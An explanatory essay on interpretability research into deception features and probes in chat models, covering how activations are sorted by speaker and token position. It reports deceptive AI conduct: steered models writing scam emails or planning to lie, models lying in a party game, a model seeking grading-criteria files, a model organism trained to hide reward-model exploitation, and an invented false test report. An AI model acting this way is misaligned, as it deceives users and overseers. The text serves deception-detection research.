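# Whose deception does a feature mark? Speaker and token position in chat transcripts

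## Deception features and the difference between monitoring and intending

A deception feature is a pattern of activity inside a language model that tends to appear when the text it is reading or writing involves lying, fraud or concealment. Researchers look for such patterns in the hope of noticing when an AI system misleads people, even if nothing in its output reveals the deception. An early example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Two months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had extracted millions of features from it, including one for scam emails. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, this feature is active when Claude reads a scam email, and presumably helps the model recognise such emails and warn the user about them. When the researchers amplified the feature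 strongly enough, the model drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

So the same feature seems to play a part in detecting fraud and can also push the model towards committing it. The feature's activation alone doesn't show which is happening. The user may have asked for help with a swindle, the assistant may be writing one, or the text may just contain a swindler's letter. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at where in the transcript the feature is active and whose words appear there.

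### A chat as the model receives it

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. The sequence includes template tokens, which are special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins or ends. A turn is one continuous message by one speaker. Each developer has its own chat format. OpenAI documents the format for its gpt-oss models in detail, with a worked example about the weather that includes nearly everything that can appear in a transcript.

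The sequence opens with a start-of-message marker, the role name "system", and a marker that separates this header from the content. The content identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the date and sets how much reasoning the model should do. An end marker closes the message. A developer message follows in the same format, specifying a friendly tone and listing the tools the model may call; most other formats would put this in the system prompt. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. After the end marker of the user's message, the software adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model begins writing. Its first message is a line of reasoning that it needs the weather function, in a channel that users should not see. Its next message is the tool call, which includes the city's name and ends in a marker at which the software stops the model and runs the tool.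 The software then inserts the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a message under the tool's name and opens another assistant message, where the model can write its answer in the channel for final replies.

In this format, the role "assistant" covers private reasoning, commands to tools and the reply to the user, which are quite different places to find a deception feature active. The tool result comes from neither the user nor the assistant. If the tool had fetched an email instead of a weather report, its message could have contained a stranger's lies. OpenAI also tells developers to drop the reasoning from the sequence once the assistant has given its final answer (tool calls are the exception), so on later turns the model no longer has its earlier reasoning in its context.

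The model's activations at a given token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Templeton and colleagues found features that track positions in a list but don't activate on its first line, probably because nothing has yet shown that the text is a list. Similarly, if a user's fraudulent request sounds innocent until its last sentence, the activations before that sentence can reflect the fraud only as a guess.

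But the model makes guesses all the time. In another test, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says he wants to be alone and that ends with "John feels". A sadness feature was already active and contributing to the prediction of "sad" before that word appeared. Something similar happens between turns. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) describes the colon after "Assistant" as a place where the model often stores information about its coming response. A deception feature active on that colon could therefore concern either the user's message, which the model has just read, or the reply it has yet to write.

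### Activations, features, probes and steering

At each token, each layer of the model holds a long list of numbers called the activation. Individual numbers mean little because each helps represent many concepts. Researchers instead work from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present.

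To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features out of many. The SAE of Templeton and colleagues approximates the activation x at a token by

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength at this token, also called its activation. The network computes each strength as fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ), where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned in training, so a strength is either zero or positive. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most features at zero. The largest of their SAEs had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in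 the activations of the model's middle layer. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, may include some of what matters for deception.

To build a probe, researchers start with responses already labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's activations, and train a classifier to predict the label from them. In a recent example, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. For the latter, a second language model judged which responses were deceptive. The researchers then fed the finished texts back through the model and fitted logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation into a probability. Any probe may learn some other difference between the honest and deceptive examples. If every deceptive example contains an instruction to deceive,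 for instance, a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

It isn't clear that SAE features detect deception better than raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two in Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. The SAE features did slightly worse or about equally well on most datasets, with some gains where deception overlapped with pressure to cause harm. The main advantage of features is that a person can look at one and say what it seems to be about.

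Both methods find correlations. To test whether a feature influences behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value at every token, left the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. In their most famous example, they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model claimed to be the bridge. This doesn't show that the model takes itself for a bridge whenever it reads a travel guide. Similarly, the fact that amplifying the scam-email feature produces a scam shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but doesn't establish what the feature's activity meant while the model was only reading.

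### What the label "deception" names

An SAE's features are numbered, not named. The scam-email feature, for example, is number 15460472 in the largest dictionary. To name a feature, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model, pull out the passages on which the feature is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what they share. For this feature, the top passages include letters to "Sir/Madam" about bitcoins and transfers of 41 million dollars, but also people remarking to each other that some message looks spammy. Some of the writers are attempting a scam and others have recognized one, but they are all writing about the same topic. "Scam emails" is a fair name for that topic, though it doesn't indicate who is scamming whom.

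The feature's label also could not have singled out the assistant, the character that developers train the model to answer as. Templeton and colleagues based the label on example passages from public web text, and neither those passages nor the text they used to train the SAE included chats between a human and an assistant.

If labels name topics, a model should sometimes lie without activating the features labelled for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports this result. The researchers had models play a party game as the secret leader of one faction. When the other players demanded to know the model's allegiance, all 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies; only one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.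 Turning down deception-labelled features in a Llama model did not stop the lying either, although the same method kept bananas out of the text when applied to a banana feature. These are preliminary results from independent researchers, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the game gives the model a role that calls for lying. Poor labels or an incomplete dictionary might also explain the results. Still, they fit with a small case from Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked to forget a word, the model claims to have done so, which is impossible for it. Templeton and colleagues noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this false answer, and amplifying it made the model admit that it still had the word.

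The word "deception" can cover a wide range of behaviour. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted a refusal to reveal the word as deceptive. Their features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate the computation of a layer. To find the features, they started at words such as "hidden" and "private" in the prompt and traced the connections forward to the output. Suppressing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Amplifying them had mixed effects, making 21% of the open answers secretive but half of the secretive ones open. The two best-connected features are labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Most people would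 call this behaviour discretion, and whoever wrote the prompt explicitly asked for it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature.

### Three readings of an active feature

When a feature labeled "deception" is active in a chat, it may reflect the user's harmful request, such as one for a letter that will trick pensioners out of their savings. It may reflect the assistant's own planned act, as when the assistant is about to report a test that it never ran. Or it may reflect a third-party agent, meaning anyone in the text other than the user and the assistant, such as the author of an email the user has pasted in, a fraudster in a news story, or a character in a novel. More than one of these readings can be true at once. If the assistant agrees to write the letter, the user's request and the assistant's act are both deceptive, though the assistant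 is deceiving the pensioners and not the user.

Anthropic ran into the problem when it searched training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for signs of misbehaviour. Its researchers flagged transcripts in which a worrying feature became unusually active, then had to discard whole groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

Knowing whose deception a feature represents doesn't settle what the model does with that representation. Monitoring means representing deception in order to recognise, assess or avoid it. Intending means representing deception as part of selecting and carrying out the assistant's own deceptive act. Claude 3 Sonnet's response to a request for a methamphetamine recipe illustrates monitoring, though of harm rather than deception. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harm, whose top passages describe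 drugs, credit-card theft and violence, so representing harm helped produce the refusal. An example of intending comes from amplifying a secrecy feature, which made the same model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. That plan was artificially induced, whereas a detector has to catch deception that arises without such intervention.

How strongly a deception feature activates doesn't show whether the model is monitoring for deception or intending to deceive. When Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer.

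Intending, in this sense, requires less than deception in the full human sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They contrast a poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Placing a language model on that scale requires knowing its beliefs and goals. Researchers can assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, but they are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a single deception feature has to exist. They expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms, and if so, an inactive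 deception feature is poor evidence of honesty.

If the deception belongs to the assistant persona, the model is more likely to be intending it than monitoring it only to the extent that deception tied to the assistant is represented more often when the assistant is about to deceive than when it is on guard against deceiving. There is some reason to expect this, because most of what a model has reason to monitor lies outside the assistant, in users' requests and strangers' emails, whereas intending by definition concerns the assistant's own act. However, the position of an activation doesn't establish whose deception it marks. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud may mention the fraud, so the feature is active on the assistant's words even though the deception is the user's. Even when the represented lie is one the assistant could tell, the model may be representing it as something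 to avoid. Anthropic found that amplifying features for transgressive actions sometimes suppresses those actions.

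## How activations are sorted by speaker and token position

The words "I can't help you deceive your landlord" come from the assistant, but the plan they describe is the user's. An analyst who sorts activations only by speaker would file this sentence with the assistant's lies. Sorting only by whose deception the text describes would put it with the user's original request, and then nobody could tell whether the feature was active while the model read the request or while it wrote the refusal. Each token therefore needs two labels, one for the speaker and one for the deceiver. Some invented examples:

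| Speaker | The user's deception | The assistant's deception | A third-party agent's deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | "Help me write my landlord a fake reference." | "You lied to me about that test." | "My landlord lied about the deposit." |
| Assistant | "I can't help you deceive your landlord." | "I ran the test and it passed." (It never ran the test.) | "The email you pasted looks like a scam." |

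Of these six sentences, only the false claim about the test is a deceptive act by the assistant. But two labels don't distinguish intending to deceive from monitoring for deception. If the assistant wrote "I shouldn't claim the test passed, because I never ran it" in its private reasoning, that sentence would get the same two labels as the lie.

### The procedure

1. Split the transcript at its template tokens and label every token with its speaker (system prompt, user, assistant or tool). Template tokens get a label of their own. It helps to divide the assistant's tokens further into reasoning, tool calls and replies.
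2. Go through the text again and label each passage with the agent whose deception it describes or carries out, which may be nobody.
3. Run the model over the whole transcript in its original chat format and save the activation at every token in the chosen layer.
4. Compute the feature's strength at every token.
5. Put tokens that share both labels into one cell and summarise the strengths in each cell.

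The second step is the hard one. A person or another language model can see that a refusal is about the user's plan, but "I ran the test and it passed" reads the same whether it is true or false, so labeling it requires a record of what the assistant did. Analysts should assign this label before they look at the activations. Otherwise they may call a passage deceptive because the feature was active there, when they are trying to find out whether the feature marks deception.

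Researchers often set the second label when they construct the data, then choose tokens by speaker. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this with probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In their deception data, the system prompt calls the assistant either honest or deceptive, the user asks for a fact, and the assistant begins the same true statement in both versions. They used only the assistant's tokens, 7 of 56 in one example, so that the probe couldn't just detect the word "deceptive". For a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, they used every speaker's tokens, since anyone can raise the stakes.

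Template tokens were left out of the high-stakes data because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, which diluted the average. For deception, it makes sense to give them a separate cell instead, because a feature active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn could concern either the request before them or the reply after them.

The model's activations on assistant tokens can depend on everything earlier in the transcript. The speaker label therefore records where researchers took the measurement, but the information measured may have come from an earlier part of the transcript. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets has 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. The user's question and the assistant's answer are word for word the same in both versions, and only the system prompt's account of the situation makes the answer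 deceptive. Their best probe, applied only to activations from the answer, still reached an AUROC of 0.992. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, and 0.5 is guessing.) The exact figure is uncertain with only 54 examples, but the probe must have picked up information that came from the system prompt.

### Three summaries that can disagree

Let f(t) be the feature's strength at token t, and let speaker s have n(s) tokens. Three common summaries are

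peak(s) = the largest f(t) among the tokens of s

mean(s) = (sum of f(t) over the tokens of s) / n(s)

share(s) = (sum of f(t) over the tokens of s) / (sum of f(t) over all tokens)

The same formulas work for a cell if s stands for a pair of labels instead of a speaker.

In an invented transcript with 400 user tokens and 100 assistant tokens, the feature's activation has a mean of 0.30 and a peak of 6.0 on the user's tokens, and a mean of 0.90 and a peak of 4.0 on the assistant's.

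| Summary | User | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 | 100 |
| Peak | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |
| Share of total | 57% | 43% |

Total and peak activation are higher on the user turn, but mean activation is three times as high on the assistant turn. A paper that reported only one of these measures could accurately describe the feature as "mainly active" on either speaker, depending on which measure it reported.

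The disagreement comes largely from length. If the user had also pasted in 400 tokens of harmless text on which the feature was inactive, the user's mean would have halved to 0.15, and only the token count would have changed with it. If the assistant had written 300 tokens at the same mean, its total would have been 270 and it would have led on share as well.

The second label can change the conclusion again. Suppose that 30 of the assistant's tokens belong to a refusal that describes the user's plan, with a mean activation of 2.8. The assistant's high mean then comes from the refusal, which accounts for 84 of the assistant's total activation of 90, while the other 70 tokens have a mean of less than 0.09. If the user's total of 120 also falls entirely on text about that plan, then 204 of the combined 210, or 97%, falls on text about the user's deception.

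Differences in response length can also skew averages across transcripts. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how confident models are when they deceive, first averages word probabilities within each response and then averages over responses. One of the models, GLM, wrote responses three to five times as long as the others did, so pooling all tokens would have given its responses disproportionate weight. The same problem arises with feature strengths.

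### Means, maxima and windows

A detector has to reduce each transcript, or each speaker's part of it, to a single score, a step called pooling. The two obvious choices, the mean and the maximum, fail in opposite ways on long text.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the target is the user's intent, not deception. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, some with a harmful request inserted among large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks. One that relied on its highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

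Scoring a text by its maximum activation causes more false alarms in longer texts. Suppose a cut-off is set so that 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts exceed it somewhere. A harmless 10,000-token text has ten times as many chances to exceed it, so if each thousand tokens behaved independently, about 10% of such texts would. Neighbouring passages resemble each other, so the real increase is usually smaller.

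A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a suspicious phrase can still stand out. Kramár and colleagues' probe, which used ten-token windows with learned weights inside each window, missed 3% of the long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that uses all windows but gives more weight to those with higher scores.

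Averaging activations across tokens works better than using the last token alone when the property belongs to a conversation as a whole. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got their best results from the plain mean and two kinds of weighted average, while a last-token probe did consistently badly. They think this is because judging the stakes often requires the context of every token. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false belief. The replies in their data followed a template ("I believe the city of Bishkek is in ...") and differed in little more than the final word, so last-token probes did best and mean-pooled probes did worst.

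If an assistant keeps up a cover story through a whole reply, the deception might show in the mean score, while one false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate report probably calls for windows or a maximum. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than pooling did. What a probe learned to detect as deception may therefore matter more than how its scores are pooled, at least when the texts don't change drastically in length.

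### How Anthropic screened Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the maximum at large scale when it screened Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. It began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), unsafe behaviour and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, in which only one side contains the concept, and the researchers used these to pick out the relevant SAE features. They added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

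At intervals during training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's maximum activation over the whole transcript. They flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection of typical transcripts. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed clusters that only involved reading about the concept or writing fiction. Another filter checked the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the worst ones. In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files containing the grading criteria. The researchers sometimes mitigated training problems found this way, but they never trained the model directly on the feature activations.

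This in effect applies the second label to groups of transcripts at the end instead of to tokens at the start. It saves a great deal of labelling, and the published examples show that it can find real problems, but it depends on a few assumptions.

One assumption is that each flagged transcript has a single explanation. In the invented transcript above, the maximum of 6.0 lies in the user's turn. With a cut-off at 5.0, the pipeline would flag the transcript because of what the user wrote. It might then discard the whole transcript as a case of reading, including the assistant's own peak of 4.0. Using a separate maximum and cut-off for each speaker would avoid this error.

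The filter also relies on Claude to distinguish engaging in misconduct from reading about it or depicting it in fiction. This is easiest when the misconduct is visible in the text. Anthropic does not say what information Claude had when it formed the clusters. If it was mostly the text, the filter would be weakest on hidden deception, where activations would be most useful.

The sorting also treats reading and fiction as harmless, which they usually are. But a model might read about a way to cheat and use it a thousand tokens later, or treat a real task as a story. And because the cut-off is relative, about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set will exceed it for any given feature, however common or rare deception is. The number of flags therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model deceives.

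### Features for a whole turn

Anthropic's method still requires someone to make sense of a great many token-level activations. An alternative is to average first and look for features afterwards. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take all the activations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in one turn and compute

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

An SAE was then trained to reconstruct x̄ in the usual way. Each turn had 128 active features on average, regardless of length. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and the data came from a public collection of real conversations.

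Averaging over a turn is meant to cancel what varies from word to word, such as grammar and spelling, and preserve what persists, such as topic and tone. In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The most active features of an ordinary per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the turn-averaged SAE included one for "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". Der and colleagues chose this example by hand for its contrast, but the method is appealing for research on deception because falsehood is rarely visible in a single word.

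Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) summarised the results in June and asked readers to treat them like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in two tests. In the first, it saw descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, which often reveal specific words. The second test compared coverage, or how completely the features describe the turn, and the judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The full paper reports 79.7% for a direct comparison with per-token features ranked by their maximum.

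The coverage result is somewhat fragile. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way of fixing its format, the preference for turn-averaged features in the direct comparison dropped to 50.6%, roughly chance. Three other configurations of the judge preferred those features in 68% to 84% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that the judge was unreliable when given the start of its answer, which is plausible, but the size of the advantage still depends on how the judge is set up.

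Because a turn has only one speaker, turn-averaged features already have a speaker label, but they lose the information needed for the other label. If the assistant refuses to deceive a landlord, warns about a scam email and then lies about a test in one turn, the average mixes the three. A feature's own label won't always help either. Der and colleagues compared a model's answers when it was told to make up facts with its answers when it was told to state only what it was certain of. The turn-averaged feature that most favoured the made-up answers was labelled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events".

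If an SAE was trained only on assistant turns, a difference between user and assistant cells might partly reflect how well the SAE fits each of them. One such SAE reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than assistant turns, and training on both largely removed the gap.

### How averaging hides a short passage

If a deception feature has a strength of 8.0 on five tokens of a 1,000-token assistant reply and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.04. A reply in which the feature stays at 0.05 throughout, perhaps because the topic is fraud prevention, has a higher mean, although its maximum is 160 times lower.

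It gets worse if one averages the activations and then applies an SAE trained on single tokens. The strength of a feature in such an SAE is typically zero until a weighted sum of the activation passes a threshold. Imagine, again with invented numbers, that the sum is 5 above the threshold at 10 tokens and 1 below it at 190 others. Computing the strengths first and averaging afterwards gives 50/200 = 0.25. Averaging first gives (50 − 190)/200 = −0.7, which is below the threshold, so the feature appears to be completely inactive. (For a linear probe without a threshold, the order makes no difference.)

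An SAE trained on turn averages avoids this mismatch because its thresholds suit averages, but averaging still smooths away local details such as a brief lie in a long honest answer. The mismatch is considerable. When Der and colleagues fed turn averages to their per-token SAE, its reconstruction error was 0.355 as a fraction of the average squared size of the input, compared with 0.162 on the single tokens it was trained on.

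### Forty-three features for concealment

One small study shows how much can depend on which tokens are averaged. It used a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. This one is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training) and to hide that it does so. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* summarises his earlier analysis of 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, where one response conceals the objective and the other confesses it. Both pieces are posts on the forum LessWrong by one independent researcher, and they cover only one model organism and one layer.

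For each pair, Hoffend ran only the final assistant response through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens and passed the average to an SAE with 65,536 features. He reported 43 features that were more active on concealment, even after a strict correction for testing so many features at once. The passages that most activated one of them often began with praise such as "That's an excellent question" and then changed the subject. Another was active on stock phrases about being an AI language model.

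To control for context, he repeated the analysis on whole conversations, including the prompt and all earlier turns, and the effect vanished. He concluded that the patterns are localised in the response.

The control supports a narrower conclusion. The two conversations in a pair share their prompt, and activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations must be identical until the responses diverge. Including these shared tokens in the average can dilute a difference in the response. If 900 shared tokens precede two responses of 100 tokens each, the difference between the averages shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the SAE's thresholds may then remove the rest. So the control shows that pooling over all speakers' tokens can hide a real difference on the assistant's tokens, which is a good reason to sort by speaker, but it provides little evidence about where the model represents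 concealment.

The control also changed two things at once. In the main analysis, the model received only the response, without a prompt. The 43 features therefore distinguish two kinds of text read out of context, and nothing in the input established that the assistant was concealing something from a user who had asked. The original Llama model, without the special training, showed about half of the difference on the feature for praise and deflection, which suggests that the feature partly responds to the wording.

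Training also matters. Hoffend ran the same texts through versions of the model from three stages of its training. The differences on the two deflection features were close to zero in the first two versions and appeared only after the last stage, in which the model learned to resist interrogation. Wording alone can't explain the change, since the texts were identical.

Hoffend acknowledges that he used tests for independent samples on paired data, and that averaging before applying the SAE may have distorted the features. One of his five examples of features that passed has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. He did no steering, so there is no evidence that any of the features contributes to concealment. A better test of the role of context would be to run the model on the full conversation, compute the features at each token, and compare only the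 tokens of the final response.

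## Activation on the user's turn and the recognition of harmful requests

Suppose a user asks for help with a fake reference from a landlord, and a deception feature activates on the request. The model may have recognised that the request involves deceiving someone. It may also have inferred a motive the user never stated, as it might if the user had asked only for a letter "in my old landlord's name". Both explanations concern the user's conduct. The model may instead be preparing its reply, which could be a refusal or the forged reference, and the activation would then concern the assistant's conduct.

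A model's recognition of harm is hard to tell apart from its refusal in ordinary data because chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. To separate the two, researchers need cases where the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. The most detailed work of this kind is about harm in general, not deception.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

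In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt separately for harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Removing this direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work found whole families of directions that can control refusal, according to the short history in *Minionese* (2026). A model without the refusal direction might still recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway, though some researchers concluded that it sees harmful requests as harmless.

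Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two token positions in three small open models: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the template tokens between that instruction and the model's reply.

The researchers first deleted these template tokens, so that the model had to continue straight from the instruction. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B. The template tokens evidently help to produce refusals, although the unfamiliar format may also have weakened them. All three models still refused most harmful requests without the template tokens, so preparing a refusal can't depend on those tokens alone.

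Next, they measured which of two groups an activation h resembles more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, μ₂ is the average for harmless requests that it accepted, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful requests. Since the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, the informative cases are the model's mistakes, such as Llama 3's refusal to answer the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

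At the last instruction token, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled the harmful group, and activations for harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled the harmless group. At the last template token, the activations instead clustered by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement at the two tokens before the end of the instruction and at every template token. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistakes clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

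Punctuation is a possible confound. Some of the printed harmful requests end without a full stop, while the harmless questions end in a question mark. If the two groups tend to end differently, they could separate for that reason, and clustering alone can't rule this out.

If the clusters do reflect harmfulness, a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the last instruction token still resembled the harmful cluster almost as much as before. Similarly, a model might recognise a request as fraudulent and then commit the fraud.

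### The reply inversion task

To test whether these patterns influence behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed directions from the differences between group averages. The harmfulness direction runs from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, measured at the last instruction token. The refusal direction runs from the average for accepted requests to the average for refused ones, measured at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

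However, adding either direction also makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama 3, the model refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and all of them with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Because both directions can cause refusals, it is unclear whether they represent different things or are just two ways of triggering a refusal.

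The reply inversion task separates these possibilities by making "No" the answer for harmless requests. After the user's instruction, the researchers added a question such as whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering then had different effects on harmless requests:

| Direction added | Ordinary request | Request followed by the harm question |
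|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Tends to refuse | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

Both directions would keep the answer at "No" if they only made refusal-like words more likely, and both would change it to "Certainly" if they changed the model's assessment of the request. The two directions also had different effects on harmful requests, where subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Because the researchers changed the activations themselves, this is causal evidence for two separate directions, one affecting the judgement of harm and the other the refusal. It also makes the punctuation explanation less likely, since there is no obvious reason for a direction for question marks to change a judgement of harm.

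Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different sets of tokens, which makes the comparison imperfect. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the harm question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template, because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. That suggests the directions work differently. Still, the opposite answers could partly reflect where each direction was added. Applying the harmfulness direction to all tokens as well would have helped to settle this.

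A later attempt to repeat the result had mixed success. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) steered along a harm direction and changed 33% of the judgements of Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. But a stricter test on the Llama model compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength. In that test, the harm direction changed none of the answers and even pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for the Llama models.

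### Layers, models and kinds of harm

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both directions in five model families and at two model sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers, from about layer 20. An analyst who looked only at middle layers could mistake a coming refusal for recognition of harm, or the reverse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), by contrast, reports that in a multilingual model the change in activations accompanying a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

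How researchers construct the harm and refusal directions also affects how similar they are. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction token, the similarity was 0.977. Those two directions were bound to be similar, regardless of their labels, because overlapping sets of examples defined them.

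Models may not represent harmfulness as a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made Qwen2 judge all requests about hate, harassment and violence harmless, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. A detector that the researchers built from Qwen2's activations caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts in each category of an unfamiliar dataset, and 83% to 95% after they added a few examples from that dataset. Results for harm in general may therefore not carry over to deception.

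### Recognising harm and guessing at motives

The request about strangling options shows that the harmfulness direction can respond to more than violent words, but wording still matters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. A deception feature might likewise be active on a novelist's question about forgery.

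A model can also recognise harmful content without recognising a harmful purpose. Reblitz-Richardson tested models on requests whose intent was harmful to varying degrees. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten, but OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of even the most severe ones. This suggests that OLMo's refusals depend more on surface signs of harm in a request than on what the user wants to achieve.

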